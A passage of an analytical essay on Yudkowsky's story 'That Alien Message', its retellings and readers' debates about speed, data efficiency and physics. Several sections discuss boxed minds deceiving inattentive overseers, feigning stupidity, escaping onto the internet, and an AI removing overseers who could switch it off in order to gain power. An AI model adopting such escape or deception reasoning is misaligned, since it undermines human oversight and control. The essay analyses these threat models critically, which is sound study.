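Nearly all of the three days that pass for the aliens go to laboratory work and mail, which faster thinking can't shorten. The humans need about 200 years of thought: seventy for the first seven grids, a generation for the physics papers and a century for protein folding. This excludes their study of the aliens' minds, which Yudkowsky doesn't time separately. If the humans' speed advantage were smaller, those 200 years would take longer on the aliens' clock.

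| Speed ratio | Time for the box in three outside days | Outside time for 200 years of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 days | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 82 years | 1 week |
| 1,000,000 | about 8,200 years | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 61 billion | 500 million years | 0.1 seconds |

The plot would barely change if the humans' speed advantage were cut to as little as a million to one. At 10,000 to one, their thinking would add a week, so they would escape in ten days instead of three, despite thinking six million times slower than in the story.

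If the humans thought 100 times faster than the aliens, the same thinking would take two years of alien time, giving the aliens many more chances to become suspicious or get bored and switch the box off. The humans would still have an advantage in conversation. The half hour in which they talk their way onto the internet would last them fifty hours, long enough to sleep on a difficult answer.

So the humans need a large ratio, but it could be far lower than 61 billion. At a lower ratio, the story would lose the ten-year waits between grids, which make the speed vivid but aren't needed for the escape. At 10,000 to one, a webcam taking 30 pictures a second would deliver a new one every five and a half minutes. The physicists could still save three pictures and study them for thirty years, or about 26 hours for the aliens, but they would no longer have to wait for the next one.

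### Fewer people, and less clever ones

Reducing the number of minds does more damage. Almost the whole of the story's Earth works on the first grids. If that includes six million potential Einsteins, seventy years of decoding comes to 420 million Einstein-years. The crew of nine clones would need much longer to do the same work:

420,000,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 47,000,000 years

At the story's ratio, this is less than seven hours for the aliens, so the escape still succeeds. At a million to one, it is 47 years, so the overseers would have to leave the box running for most of their careers.

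This is a worst case, because millions of people working on one puzzle mostly repeat each other's work. Later in the story, when the aliens' physics papers arrive, Yudkowsky has the crew raise only twenty extra Einsteins to deal with them.

Intelligence matters less than the story's opening suggests. Yudkowsky thinks our own civilization could decode the message, and he gives the story's humans an average IQ of 140 to make success more certain. If people as smart as Einstein were as rare in the story as they are now, and the first seventy years of work took a thousand times as long, the aliens would wait another 36 seconds.

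One commenter doubted that a high average IQ would make Einsteins common, since the physicist Richard Feynman reportedly scored only 124. Others answered that he might have taken a poor test, or that IQ measures only part of what a physicist needs. Yudkowsky's figures are consistent with a physicist needing more than a high IQ. About one person in a million scores above 171 on our scale. If the average rose to 140 and the spread stayed the same, about one in 55 would score that high, but in the story only one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein.

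Another commenter asked whether intelligence is a single thing or a collection of tricks for getting around in the world. The commenter imagined people who travel only on foot worrying about an "Artificial Runner" that could outrun them all. It would be useful for fetching milk, but nobody would expect it to wipe out humanity. Someone replied that running doesn't help anyone build a faster runner, whereas intelligence helps people build more intelligent machines. That is a good answer in general, but in the story the people in the box escape without building an AI.

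### "So, um, let's not then"

The sceptic who overestimated the story's speed 1,600-fold, posting as bambi, thought the danger in its premise was avoidable. If the danger comes from building something as smart as billions of clever people, giving it a vast universe to develop in and then ignoring it, bambi wrote, "So, um, let's not then".

Someone answered bambi much later that if building one thing would make us lose, it doesn't follow that we're safe as long as we don't build it. By bambi's logic, we would be immune to nuclear weapons because we lack the resources to simulate the solar system.

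The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to fear a smaller AI. Dennett's method of changing one setting at a time gives some reason, because the minds' speed, number and talent can each be reduced a long way without preventing the escape. But they can't all be reduced that far together. On the worst-case count, nine minds running 10,000 times faster than the overseers would need 4,700 years of the overseers' time just to decode the grids. So bambi was partly right about the resources, and Dennett's method can miss the combined effect of several reductions.

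Another reader called the difference in speed "completely unrealistic" and warned people not to change their beliefs because of a work of fiction. Someone replied that such fiction mainly helps counter the habit of thinking that whatever is hard to imagine can't be true. The critic agreed and was happy to use the story with people who assume a machine must think at a human pace, but not as evidence of how fast machines will think.

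### What the people in the box already know

Several early commenters thought the humans' real advantage was their science. One said the Einsteins can decipher the outside world because they already have a world to compare it with. They know about projections, forces and falling objects before the first star flickers. An AI with only a few frames of video would start without that knowledge.

Yudkowsky tries to answer this objection in the story. He says people who had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat grid would still think of the idea, because their mathematicians would have invented vector spaces anyway. They would also have calculus, which is useful for problems unrelated to billiard balls. This only partly answers the objection, because his mathematicians grew up in a world full of objects.

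People rely heavily on what they already know. The recent essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people played a simple platform game. Players normally finished it in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that a ladder or a monster could no longer be recognized by sight, finishing took over twenty minutes, and players explored almost at random. Even these players knew that things stay where they are when nobody is looking.

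The best reply in the 2008 thread accepts that the humans have this advantage but points out that a real AI would have it too. Even an AI that could only read the internet would have everything people have written there, and would not need to reconstruct physics from a webcam. In this respect Yudkowsky's humans are worse off than a real AI would be, because they have to work out their overseers' physics from pictures, whereas an AI could start with its overseers' textbooks.

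This reply makes the escape more believable, but it also makes the story's moral about evidence less relevant to the escape, because an AI that can look up general relativity doesn't have to infer it from a falling apple.

### How much data a learner needs

Today's AI systems learn almost the opposite way from Yudkowsky's ideal. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as many tokens as a person.

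Patel argues that developers can't close this gap just by making models bigger. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error roughly follows the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the amount of training data. E, A, B, α and β are constants. Making the model infinitely large would remove the middle term but not the last one. With the best-known published exponents, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, this change would let a model that already splits its computing budget well between size and data reach the same error with about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far below a million.

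He adds that this may not matter commercially, because a developer pays for the training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that much of the gap comes from an unfair comparison. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning how objects and people move. A trained language model can also learn quickly, often picking up a new notation from a single example. Patel replies that educated people don't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while developers still pay large numbers of experts to teach a trained model each new skill. Both are right, because picking something up during a conversation is different from acquiring a lasting skill.

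Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience and AI researcher, also objected in the comments on the essay. If earlier experience fully explained how quickly a teenager learns to drive, someone could give a general learning program 18 years of games, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Nobody knows how to do this. The essayist agreed that some ideas are missing, but thought they would look much like existing methods.

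Gwern Branwen points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That would be hard to explain if the amount of sensory data were crucial. A commenter's objection from 2008, that people can analyse the grids only because they have taken in an extremely rich stream of sensations since birth, therefore looks weak now. Branwen also doubts that choosing what to explore explains why children learn efficiently, since the things they choose don't look especially informative.

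Some of the most efficient learning programs need less data because they do more computation. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what will happen in a video game, uses those predictions to plan, and trains repeatedly on its past experience. After the equivalent of two hours' play, its median score across a set of Atari games was 1.29 times the human benchmark, though it did badly at some long games with few rewards.

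Yudkowsky's physicists do this on a larger scale when they spend ten years on each grid. A faster mind can think longer about each piece of data before the next one arrives, so speed and evidence efficiency are not entirely separate.

### Three frames of an apple

The longest-running dispute about the story concerns a superintelligence that has no textbooks and watches an apple fall. Yudkowsky expects it to have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. He thinks it might consider the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

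In April 2023, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In the post, titotal interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that the AI would consider Newton's law of gravity very likely after three frames of the apple, and that it would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal thinks both claims are wrong.

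According to Newton, all masses attract each other, and a webcam can't detect that attraction between apples. Suppose two apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart. The force between them is

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

If nothing else acted on the apples, their gravity would move each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gets a tenth of this, having forgotten to divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder than that gravity. On video, the two apples fall side by side without getting any closer, which looks more like evidence against Newton's claim that they attract each other than evidence for it.

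The AI would also have simpler explanations for the fall than Newton's. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything in the same way. To reach Newton's explanation, the AI would have to suppose there is an object outside the picture some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in it.

General relativity is harder still. The classic evidence for it came from Mercury, whose orbit drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and from starlight that bends slightly as it passes the Sun. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by only about one part in a billion. An apple falls about two centimetres between the first and third frames of an ordinary video, so the predictions for where it is by the third frame differ by less than the width of an atom.

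titotal also plays a trick on the reader. The post includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to work out how an AI could find general relativity in them. Both turn out to be computer graphics, and the programs that drew them contain neither Einstein's gravity nor Newton's.

Yudkowsky's defenders have some good answers. He said only that the AI would consider general relativity, a weaker claim than the one titotal attacks. A real photograph also contains far more than a falling object. A commenter on *That Alien Message*, apparently a physics undergraduate, listed clues in water droplets, heat ripples and the colour of the sky, and sketched a route from them through the behaviour of gases and light to electromagnetism, and then towards relativity. But someone else had already pointed out that a colour camera records only three numbers for each point, which discards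 most of the information in the light. The commenter also admitted that the AI would have trouble working out what things are made of.

The disagreement depends largely on what it means to consider a hypothesis. In Solomonoff induction, each extra bit in a theory's shortest description halves its initial probability. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to describe than Newton's theory. It starts out 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times less probable, and three frames of an apple don't improve its odds. It is still considered in the sense that Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some probability.

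A machine with limited computing power can't consider every theory. If it tried them in order of length, it would have to get through at least 10³⁰ between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's general relativity, which would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion theories a second. It would need a better reason than length to consider general relativity. Einstein had one because special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time, makes the step to general relativity much shorter. Yudkowsky's defenders think a superintelligence that knew enough mathematics might find general relativity the more natural theory from the start.

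Yudkowsky could be right on the weak reading, but an AI can't do much with a correct theory if it also holds countless wrong ones. titotal asks whether the AI could use what it learned to achieve anything, and by that standard three frames are not enough. Even Yudkowsky's physicists are still revising their equations when the third grid arrives.

The humans in the story also soon run out of things to learn, and more time to think doesn't help much when each new frame is nearly the same as the last. One commenter complained that humanity finds the laws of another universe in three frames and then gets little more than the word "rock" from the next hundred thousand. titotal makes a similar point about the apple, asking what an AI could learn from the 21st frame that it hadn't learned from the first twenty.

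### Experiments

Another early commenter granted the AI great intelligence but asked how it would learn anything new without experiments. Many theories might fit the existing data, and choosing between them requires building better equipment and waiting for results. Another reader gave a simpler example. To find out what dropping a rock does, you have to drop one and compare it with one you didn't drop.

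titotal's example is Henry Cavendish, who measured the gravitational pull between lead balls in the eighteenth century. He needed a large, heavy ball, a specially built balance, and an enclosure to keep out the slightest draught. Nobody could have taken that measurement by accident from a video of something else. titotal expects an AI to work out the laws of physics much faster than people did if it has the same experimental results, but not without them.

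Yudkowsky's humans avoid most of this problem by reading about the aliens' experiments and learning more from them than the aliens had. An AI could do the same with ours. But when it needed a result nobody had, it would have to wait for somebody to do the experiment, however fast it thought. titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more to go on than two pictures, and doesn't expect the argument to reassure anyone.

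In 2008, one commenter suggested testing Yudkowsky's claim on a small scale by giving a simple learning program three frames of a ball and seeing whether it came up with anything like modern physics. Yudkowsky answered that any AI capable of passing would kill everyone unless its builders had already made it safe, so the test would be "expensive experimental evidence".

People are now trying a less extreme version with text. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein Test". Developers would train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The AI would have centuries of physics to work from, including special relativity and the puzzle of Mercury's orbit, so its task would be much closer to Einstein's than to the story's example of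 the falling apple.

Some developers have trained models on old texts. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one that learned from 22 billion tokens written before 1900, about 110 times Patel's estimate for a person. Its developer then gave it results that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as radioactive decay, and trained it to work out why. This is easier than what Einstein did, because the developer picks out the important evidence for the model.

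Such tests are unreliable if modern knowledge has slipped into the old texts. In an Einstein test, one modern footnote about curved space could give away the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checked several historical models against 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that their knowledge generally stopped at their cutoff dates. But this doesn't prove that their texts were clean, because a model that can't recall events from before its cutoff would also fail to recall later ones, even if its texts mentioned them.

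### Overseers who pay attention

The aliens never look inside the simulation they are running, where billions of people have discussed the flickering stars on their blogs and planned how to fool whoever is responsible. A single curious alien with the right software could have read about the plan.

A high speed ratio makes this kind of supervision difficult. To follow everything a single mind thinks at 100 times human speed, overseers would need about a hundred people reading at once, and at 10,000 times they would need ten thousand. They could use software to pick out the suspicious parts, if they trusted it. Besides pausing the box, overseers could run it slowly enough to keep up, which would remove the greatest advantage the story's humans have.

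One commenter proposed much more drastic precautions, such as computers that destroy themselves at the first sign of an anomaly or contain radioactive parts that decay before an AI has had time to develop. Another replied that nobody would pay for this until it was too late, and that ordinary software has so many bugs that the computers would keep destroying themselves. A third thought the AI would get around the precautions by persuading enough of the people in charge.

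Attention is probably the easiest of the five knobs for real developers to turn. Yudkowsky's aliens could have prevented this escape by refusing internet access. But developers now routinely connect AI systems to the internet because it makes them more useful, so a real AI could often skip the thirty minutes of persuasion.

### Why would they harm the aliens?

Yudkowsky leaves the aliens' fate open, and some readers thought the humans had no reason to harm them. One suspected that people in that position "would be happy to cooperate" with their simulators. Another thought most people would want to worship them.

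Others expected a conflict even if nobody in the box hated the aliens. One commenter argued that the people inside would want to control the computer they were living on, because they couldn't rely on the aliens to protect it from an asteroid. The aliens might well see this as an attack. Someone objected that he would gladly help an AI he had built if it wanted a body. But the people in the box can't be sure that their aliens are as generous, and if they ask and the aliens refuse, they will have revealed their plan.

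In a later reply, a commenter made an argument that doesn't depend on human nature. More power helps with almost any goal, and overseers who can turn a machine off limit its power. An AI that cares nothing about people could therefore have a reason to get rid of them, if it gained more than it lost by doing so. The same commenter compared this to people's attitude to evolution, which "designed" us to have as many descendants as possible. We use contraception without feeling that we owe evolution anything.

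If we replace the humans in the story with equally capable machines that want to make paperclips, the machines can follow the same plan up to the moment of escape. The change matters more for the aliens afterwards, because only the humans might spare them out of gratitude or guilt. But minds that don't care what happens outside the box or how long they keep running would probably never try to leave, however fast and clever they are. So the escape depends on motive at least as much as on speed, and Yudkowsky can leave the motive almost unexplained because his prisoners are human.

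### Should anyone build such a mind?

RI's question about the half-billion years raises the possibility that the overseers, rather than those they oversee, are the ones doing wrong. Another commenter, Julian, asked why a friendly AI, meaning one that reliably does good by human standards, should not be a person, and Yudkowsky gave several reasons.

Yudkowsky began with the difficulty of creating a person from scratch. Its makers would have to know what makes such a life worth living, and any mistake could hurt it, whereas nobody can harm a machine that isn't a person. He also wanted this AI for a purpose ("I'm not trying to have a baby, here!"), and people have a right not to be treated merely as tools.

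His other reasons concerned the effect on everyone else. A person has a right to shape the future, and an extremely powerful person could leave existing humans with little say in it. Creating one might also mean permanently giving up humanity's place to a successor, and he didn't think one team of programmers should decide that for everybody.

Julian objected that parents take similar risks with their children, and often have them for their own enjoyment. He also argued that an AI that wanted from the beginning to be friendly would not be a slave. Yudkowsky agreed that it would not be "some tortured being in chains", but answered that its makers could still get something wrong. They can repair or switch off a machine that isn't a person, but they may have no right to alter a person who doesn't want to change. Julian came to accept starting with an AI that isn't a person, but still wondered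 what the difference was.

Nobody in the thread could explain how to tell whether an AI is conscious. One reader argued that any superintelligence would say it was, but others pointed out that a simple program can say so too. Yudkowsky also worried that an AI might predict people's behaviour using models so detailed that the models were themselves people, in which case its makers would have accidentally created many people trapped inside the machine.

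The box in the story contains billions of people with lives of their own, but Yudkowsky wanted to build a friendly AI that was not a person at all. Readers who feel sorry for the people in the box are responding sensibly to the story, but they may be wrong to feel sorry for a machine.

The characters' human motives help readers see that prisoners can plan to deceive their jailers without being cruel, and that a dangerous AI need not be evil or hate its makers. But those motives are a poor guide to what a real AI would do. Readers who expected cooperation and readers who expected war were both asking what they themselves would do in the box, so their answers are evidence about people. Overseers would have to study the AI itself to find out what it wants.

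## What changed when the inversion was retold?

By 2023 Yudkowsky was explaining the dangers of AI to large audiences, often in only a minute or two, and many of his listeners had never read the story. He still used an imagined civilization with a large speed advantage, but changed who was in it, how fast they thought and which side the listener was on.

In February 2023 he took listeners' questions for Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency. According to the *Transcript*, one listener doubted that an AI could do anything with our atoms unless somebody acted for it in the physical world. Yudkowsky began his answer by putting the listener in the place of an alien civilization with internet access from the start. Its population was a billion copies of John von Neumann, each thinking 10,000 times as fast as a human. (Von Neumann was a twentieth-century mathematician whose quickness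 astonished even his colleagues.)

At that ratio, the civilization has nearly fourteen months to think during each hour of ours. The people in the story get about six million times more, though a billion von Neumanns have much more talent than the story's six million potential Einsteins. The retelling also leaves out most of the plot, since the von Neumanns don't have to decode pictures or persuade anyone to give them internet access.

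### The host in the box

Yudkowsky spent much longer on the idea in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, released on 30 March 2023. He asked Fridman, a computer scientist who interviews people for several hours at a time, to suppose that aliens had put the whole Earth in a jar and connected it to their version of the internet. Earth runs much faster than the aliens do, so people there get a hundred years to think for every alien hour:

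100 years × 8,766 hours per year ÷ 1 hour ≈ 877,000

The result is close to Vinge's million and about 70,000 times smaller than the ratio in the story. It is also much easier to take in, because Yudkowsky gives both clocks in one sentence and in familiar units. Readers of the story don't learn the aliens' clock until near the end, and then have to do the division themselves. Here he assumes the slowness as part of the exercise and doesn't derive it from transistors and neurons. He adds that the comparison is still too weak, because a mind could be smarter than an Earth with a century to think.

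He then reduced the population of the jar to one, Fridman himself. This makes the exercise more personal, but Fridman can't hand his plans to the next generation, as the crew in the story does to get through the wait. Each second that an alien hesitated would last him ten days, so with an ordinary lifespan he would die within about an hour of the aliens' time. Fridman has to imagine himself as software that doesn't age, or else not think too carefully about the delay.

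Fridman played along but kept slipping out of the role. He started talking about manipulating the humans, as an AI on Earth might, and Yudkowsky had to remind him that he was the one in the box and that they would discuss AI later. Listeners noticed how often Yudkowsky had to correct him. One found the exchange painful and thought it would have gone better if Fridman could have chosen from a few suggested answers. Another suspected that the repetition had bored him.

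Readers of the story have less to work out for themselves than Fridman did. By the time the characters need an escape plan, readers have followed the physicists through seventy years, and Yudkowsky supplies the plan. Fridman had to invent one on camera after a few sentences of preparation. His difficulty may have come more from being questioned in public than from the inversion.

Yudkowsky also gave Fridman a motive to escape, which the humans in the 2008 story barely had. The aliens' world has cruelties that a decent person would want to stop, so Fridman could plan a takeover and still keep his own values.

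This drew an objection that hardly anyone could have made in 2008. One listener found the exercise more helpful than trying to picture somebody several times cleverer than von Neumann, but thought it assumed that an AI would be alien to us. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so the listener preferred to imagine a sped-up von Neumann in a box in a world of slow *humans*, whom he would probably regard as his own kind even if he hated factory farming. Someone replied that most possible minds are nothing like ours, and that nobody knows how to reliably steer an AI's training towards the ones that are.

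The reply may well be right, but neither of them was arguing about speed. The listener replaced the aliens and kept them slow.

Another listener asked why a mind in a box would be impatient, since code has no lifespan to use up. The new motive partly answers this. If someone in the jar wants to stop a war among the aliens, each alien hour of delay means another hour of war for the victims, whether it feels like an hour or a century inside the jar. So even someone who never gets bored has a reason to act early on the aliens' clock.

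### Back among the slow

The day before the podcast came out, TIME published Yudkowsky's short version, in which the AI is an alien civilization thinking at millions of times human speed and we are the slow creatures around it. On the podcast, the aliens were the slow ones, so anyone who came across both versions that week had to switch which side they thought of as alien.

"Millions" is vague. At two million to one, a second of our time is 23 days for the civilization, and at nine million to one it is more than three months. Either figure is enough for the article, because readers only need to picture an opponent.

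Yudkowsky puts three other comparisons just before this one: a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15, the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first, and *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. All three put the reader on the losing side. The comparison between centuries is the most interesting for speed, because people in the eleventh century thought as fast as we do but were a thousand years behind. A civilization thinking a million times faster than us would have a thousand years of thinking time in under nine hours. It couldn't do a thousand years of experiments in that time, but otherwise the speed ratio explains how one side could get centuries ahead of the other within a day.

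His warning against picturing a bookish sender of emails addresses much the same mistake he tried to prevent in 2008 by putting people in the box. In the article he corrects it with two sentences of instruction, and readers never have to plan anything from inside a box.

### The film

Two works retell the whole story at length. Alicorn's "Starwink", from August 2019, is a novelette of about 8,800 words. The YouTube channel Rational Animations released an animated film version on 7 September 2024. Arthur Frost wrote the script and Yudkowsky reviewed it.

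Frost keeps the order of events and nearly all the details of the first grid, down to the 1.005 seconds between flickers. The later dates are mostly new.

| | Story, 2008 | Film, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The physics is largely worked out | 70 years, seven grids | 40 years, five grids |
| People understand the lesson about the rock | "Millennia later" | 1,000 years later |
| The aliens explain how to reply | A million years later | 2,000 years later |
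| People born into the crew | A hundred million | "Millions" |
| Humans' time up to the escape | Half a billion years | A million years, then "lifetimes" |
| Aliens' time up to the escape | Three days | 167 minutes, then three days |

A million years in 167 minutes is a ratio of about 3.1 billion to one, a twentieth of the ratio in the story. The 167 minutes comes from the frame rate. At ten years a frame, a million years contains 100,000 frames, which last 167 minutes at ten frames a second. An alien second in the film is therefore a hundred human years, whereas Yudkowsky had told Fridman that a hundred human years passed in an alien hour.

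The slower camera makes the physics easier to believe. At ten frames a second, and with gravity like Earth's, a falling object drops about ten centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, compared with a quarter of a millimetre in the story. The internet also becomes more usable. If a signal takes 70 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, the film's characters would wait seven years for it, compared with 135 in the story, and the narrator mentions having "years to carefully prioritize" what to read.

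Other inferences get harder because a thousand years at ten years a frame is only a hundred frames, or ten seconds of video. From this, Frost's scientists conclude that the aliens probably evolved asexually and that the aliens' best minds are about as good as our average college students.

The word "lifetimes" understates the three-day wait at the end of the film. At a hundred years a second, three days is almost 26 million years, or over 300,000 lifetimes of eighty years. This wait follows the million years that the narrator talks about, so the film's humans spend about 96% of their time waiting for proteins. Yudkowsky's line about finally doing things "at a reasonable speed" also fits less well in the film, where it comes just before the 26-million-year wait. In the story, it comes after the tiny machines have built themselves. The laboratories still cause the delay, as in the original,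 but viewers would have to do the arithmetic to notice how long it is.

Shorter periods come across better. After forty years, the students who first tested themselves on the grid are ageing teachers, and there are adults who can't remember a sky without it. Viewers also see the two sides talk to each other, which the story never shows. The aliens hold up a rock, the humans say "rock", and the aliens seem happy. By then, about three thousand years have passed for the humans since the first flicker, and half a minute for the aliens.

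### Where the moral went

The film replaces the interlude with a scene in which old people explain the moral to children who wonder how anyone could have learned so much from four pictures. They say that each bit can at most halve your uncertainty, that the four pictures came to about sixteen million bits, and that the world's mathematicians had already invented most of what was needed. Nobody could mistake this scene for the end of the story, as one reader feared people would do with the original's interlude.

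The film leaves out much of the original story, including the Bayesian superintelligence, Solomonoff induction and the webcam pointed at a falling apple. It therefore avoids the claim about general relativity that readers have disputed most, and nobody in it says that Einstein wasted his evidence. The doubters are now people in the box, who find the physicists' project slightly crazy, and the aliens no longer have rationalists who make the same complaint.

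The script leaves out the superintelligence and the computers that melt when anyone tries to build a powerful AI, and it never mentions AI. It also omits the phrase "out of the box", the plainest hint in *That Alien Message*, so viewers have to make the connection themselves. One commenter on LessWrong, where people expect a story like this to be about AI, wrote, "I assume this is meant to illustrate AI risk", and reported being terrified if so. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an automatic summary of the script covers the code, the simulation and the escape in six points but doesn't mention AI.

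The film changes sides much more openly than the story does. In the story, the narrator starts saying "us" after the interlude, and readers may not notice. The film's narrator says "Let's put ourselves in their shoes", then switches to "we". Viewers therefore know exactly when they join the people in the box, though nobody tells them what those people stand for.

Frost also brings up the difference in speed earlier. About four-fifths of the way through, before the escape begins, the scientists realise that their universe is a simulation, and that this explains why they live through ten years while the aliens record one frame. In the story, the characters don't remark on the difference until they are looking back. The film's humans also have a clear motive to escape, because the aliens could switch them off.

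Both versions end on the same two advantages, being smarter and thinking faster. The last words of Yudkowsky's story are "thought faster", and the film's are "what that meant". Neither version describes what happens to the aliens, though the film's narrator says "then it was over" about the moment when the proteins are ready, which suggests things end badly for them.

### What viewers made of the wait

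A viewer of the film asked what the frozen people represent. A second answer was that the humans know their plan will take a long time and want everyone to live to see the escape. That is a good reason for people, but it has no counterpart in a computer program.

Other viewers did what Yudkowsky had hoped his readers would do in 2008 and reasoned as if they were inside the simulation. One wanted more decimal places for the 1.005 seconds, to try to work out how many fingers the aliens have. Another readily took the AI's position, but with a human interest in family history. As a superintelligence, this viewer would scan every human brain out of curiosity about their own origins, and would study the outer universe thoroughly before changing it.

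The longest criticism comes from the reader who called Frost's script a really bad analogy in the Effective Altruism Forum's comments. The reader argues that the film's humans have their own universe to compute and experiment with, while a real AI has whatever hardware people give it. Until the AI has taken over part of the world, humanity as a whole will tend to have more hardware. The reader therefore thinks it misleading to imagine an AI with "thousands of years" for experiments.

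Speed does have to be paid for in computing. On Ege Erdil's estimate of one top chip per brain, running one person at the film's ratio would take about three billion chips, assuming that engineers could spread a single train of thought over so many. The other versions look like this on the same estimate:

| Version | Minds | Speed ratio | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankless | A billion | 10,000 | 10 trillion |
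| Podcast, Earth in a jar | 8 billion | 877,000 | 7,000 trillion |
| Podcast, Fridman alone | 1 | 877,000 | 877,000 |
| Film, if the crew is nine as in the story | 9 | 3.1 billion | 28 billion |

The Bankless version has the lowest speed ratio but still needs hundreds of times as many chips as the film's crew, because it has so many minds. Only the version with Fridman alone comes anywhere near affordable. Its 877,000 chips, at 700 watts each, would draw about 600 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. The critic's objection is therefore very strong against a fast civilization but much weaker against one fast mind. Better software could also reduce all these figures.

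The same critic pointed out that the aliens in the film seem never to have run a box before. Real developers will have built many weaker AIs first, and some of those will probably have misbehaved. In the critic's version, the aliens use their first message from the stars to warn humanity that the last people they contacted got into the alien internet and killed some aliens, so they are now watching everything and will delete the universe at the first sign of trouble. Humanity would still have a century for each second that passes for the aliens, but pretending to be stupid would no longer be enough.

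Two people defended the story in part. One argued that nobody should reason from any analogy by finding the nearest story and assuming events will follow it. The other agreed that the story was a poor analogy, but thought it a fairly reasonable intuition pump for why a very superhuman AI would be a grave threat if it had the wrong goals and nothing else held it back. The second person was defending the story's feeling of being outmatched rather than its details.

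### What every version keeps

Writers have continued to link to the original since it was retold. In 2025, LessWrong posts about assumptions in AI control, consciousness and the foundations of AI alignment all linked to *That Alien Message*. In their book published that year, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors with neurons to argue that machine thought would be fast. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's one easy prediction is that, by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it.

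| Version | Who thinks fast | Who is slow | One slow second lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, 2008 | Humanity | Aliens | 1,930 years |
| Bankless, 2023 | The listener, as an alien civilization | Humans | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| TIME, 2023 | An alien civilization | Humans, including the reader | Weeks or months |
| Podcast, 2023 | Earth, then Fridman | Aliens | 10 days |
| Film, 2024 | Humanity | Aliens | 100 years |

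Every retelling keeps the difference in speed, although the ratio varies by a factor of six million. The fast side also always starts out with no body in the slow world, whether it begins with a few flickering stars or a full internet connection.

Only the longer retellings include the decoding of the pictures. Evidence was Yudkowsky's main subject in 2008, but when he had only a minute of talk or two sentences of print, he left it out and kept the point about speed.

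He also kept the fast side smarter than the slow one. The overseers in these versions never face minds that are only faster than their own, so an alarmed listener can't easily tell whether the speed or the intelligence caused the alarm.
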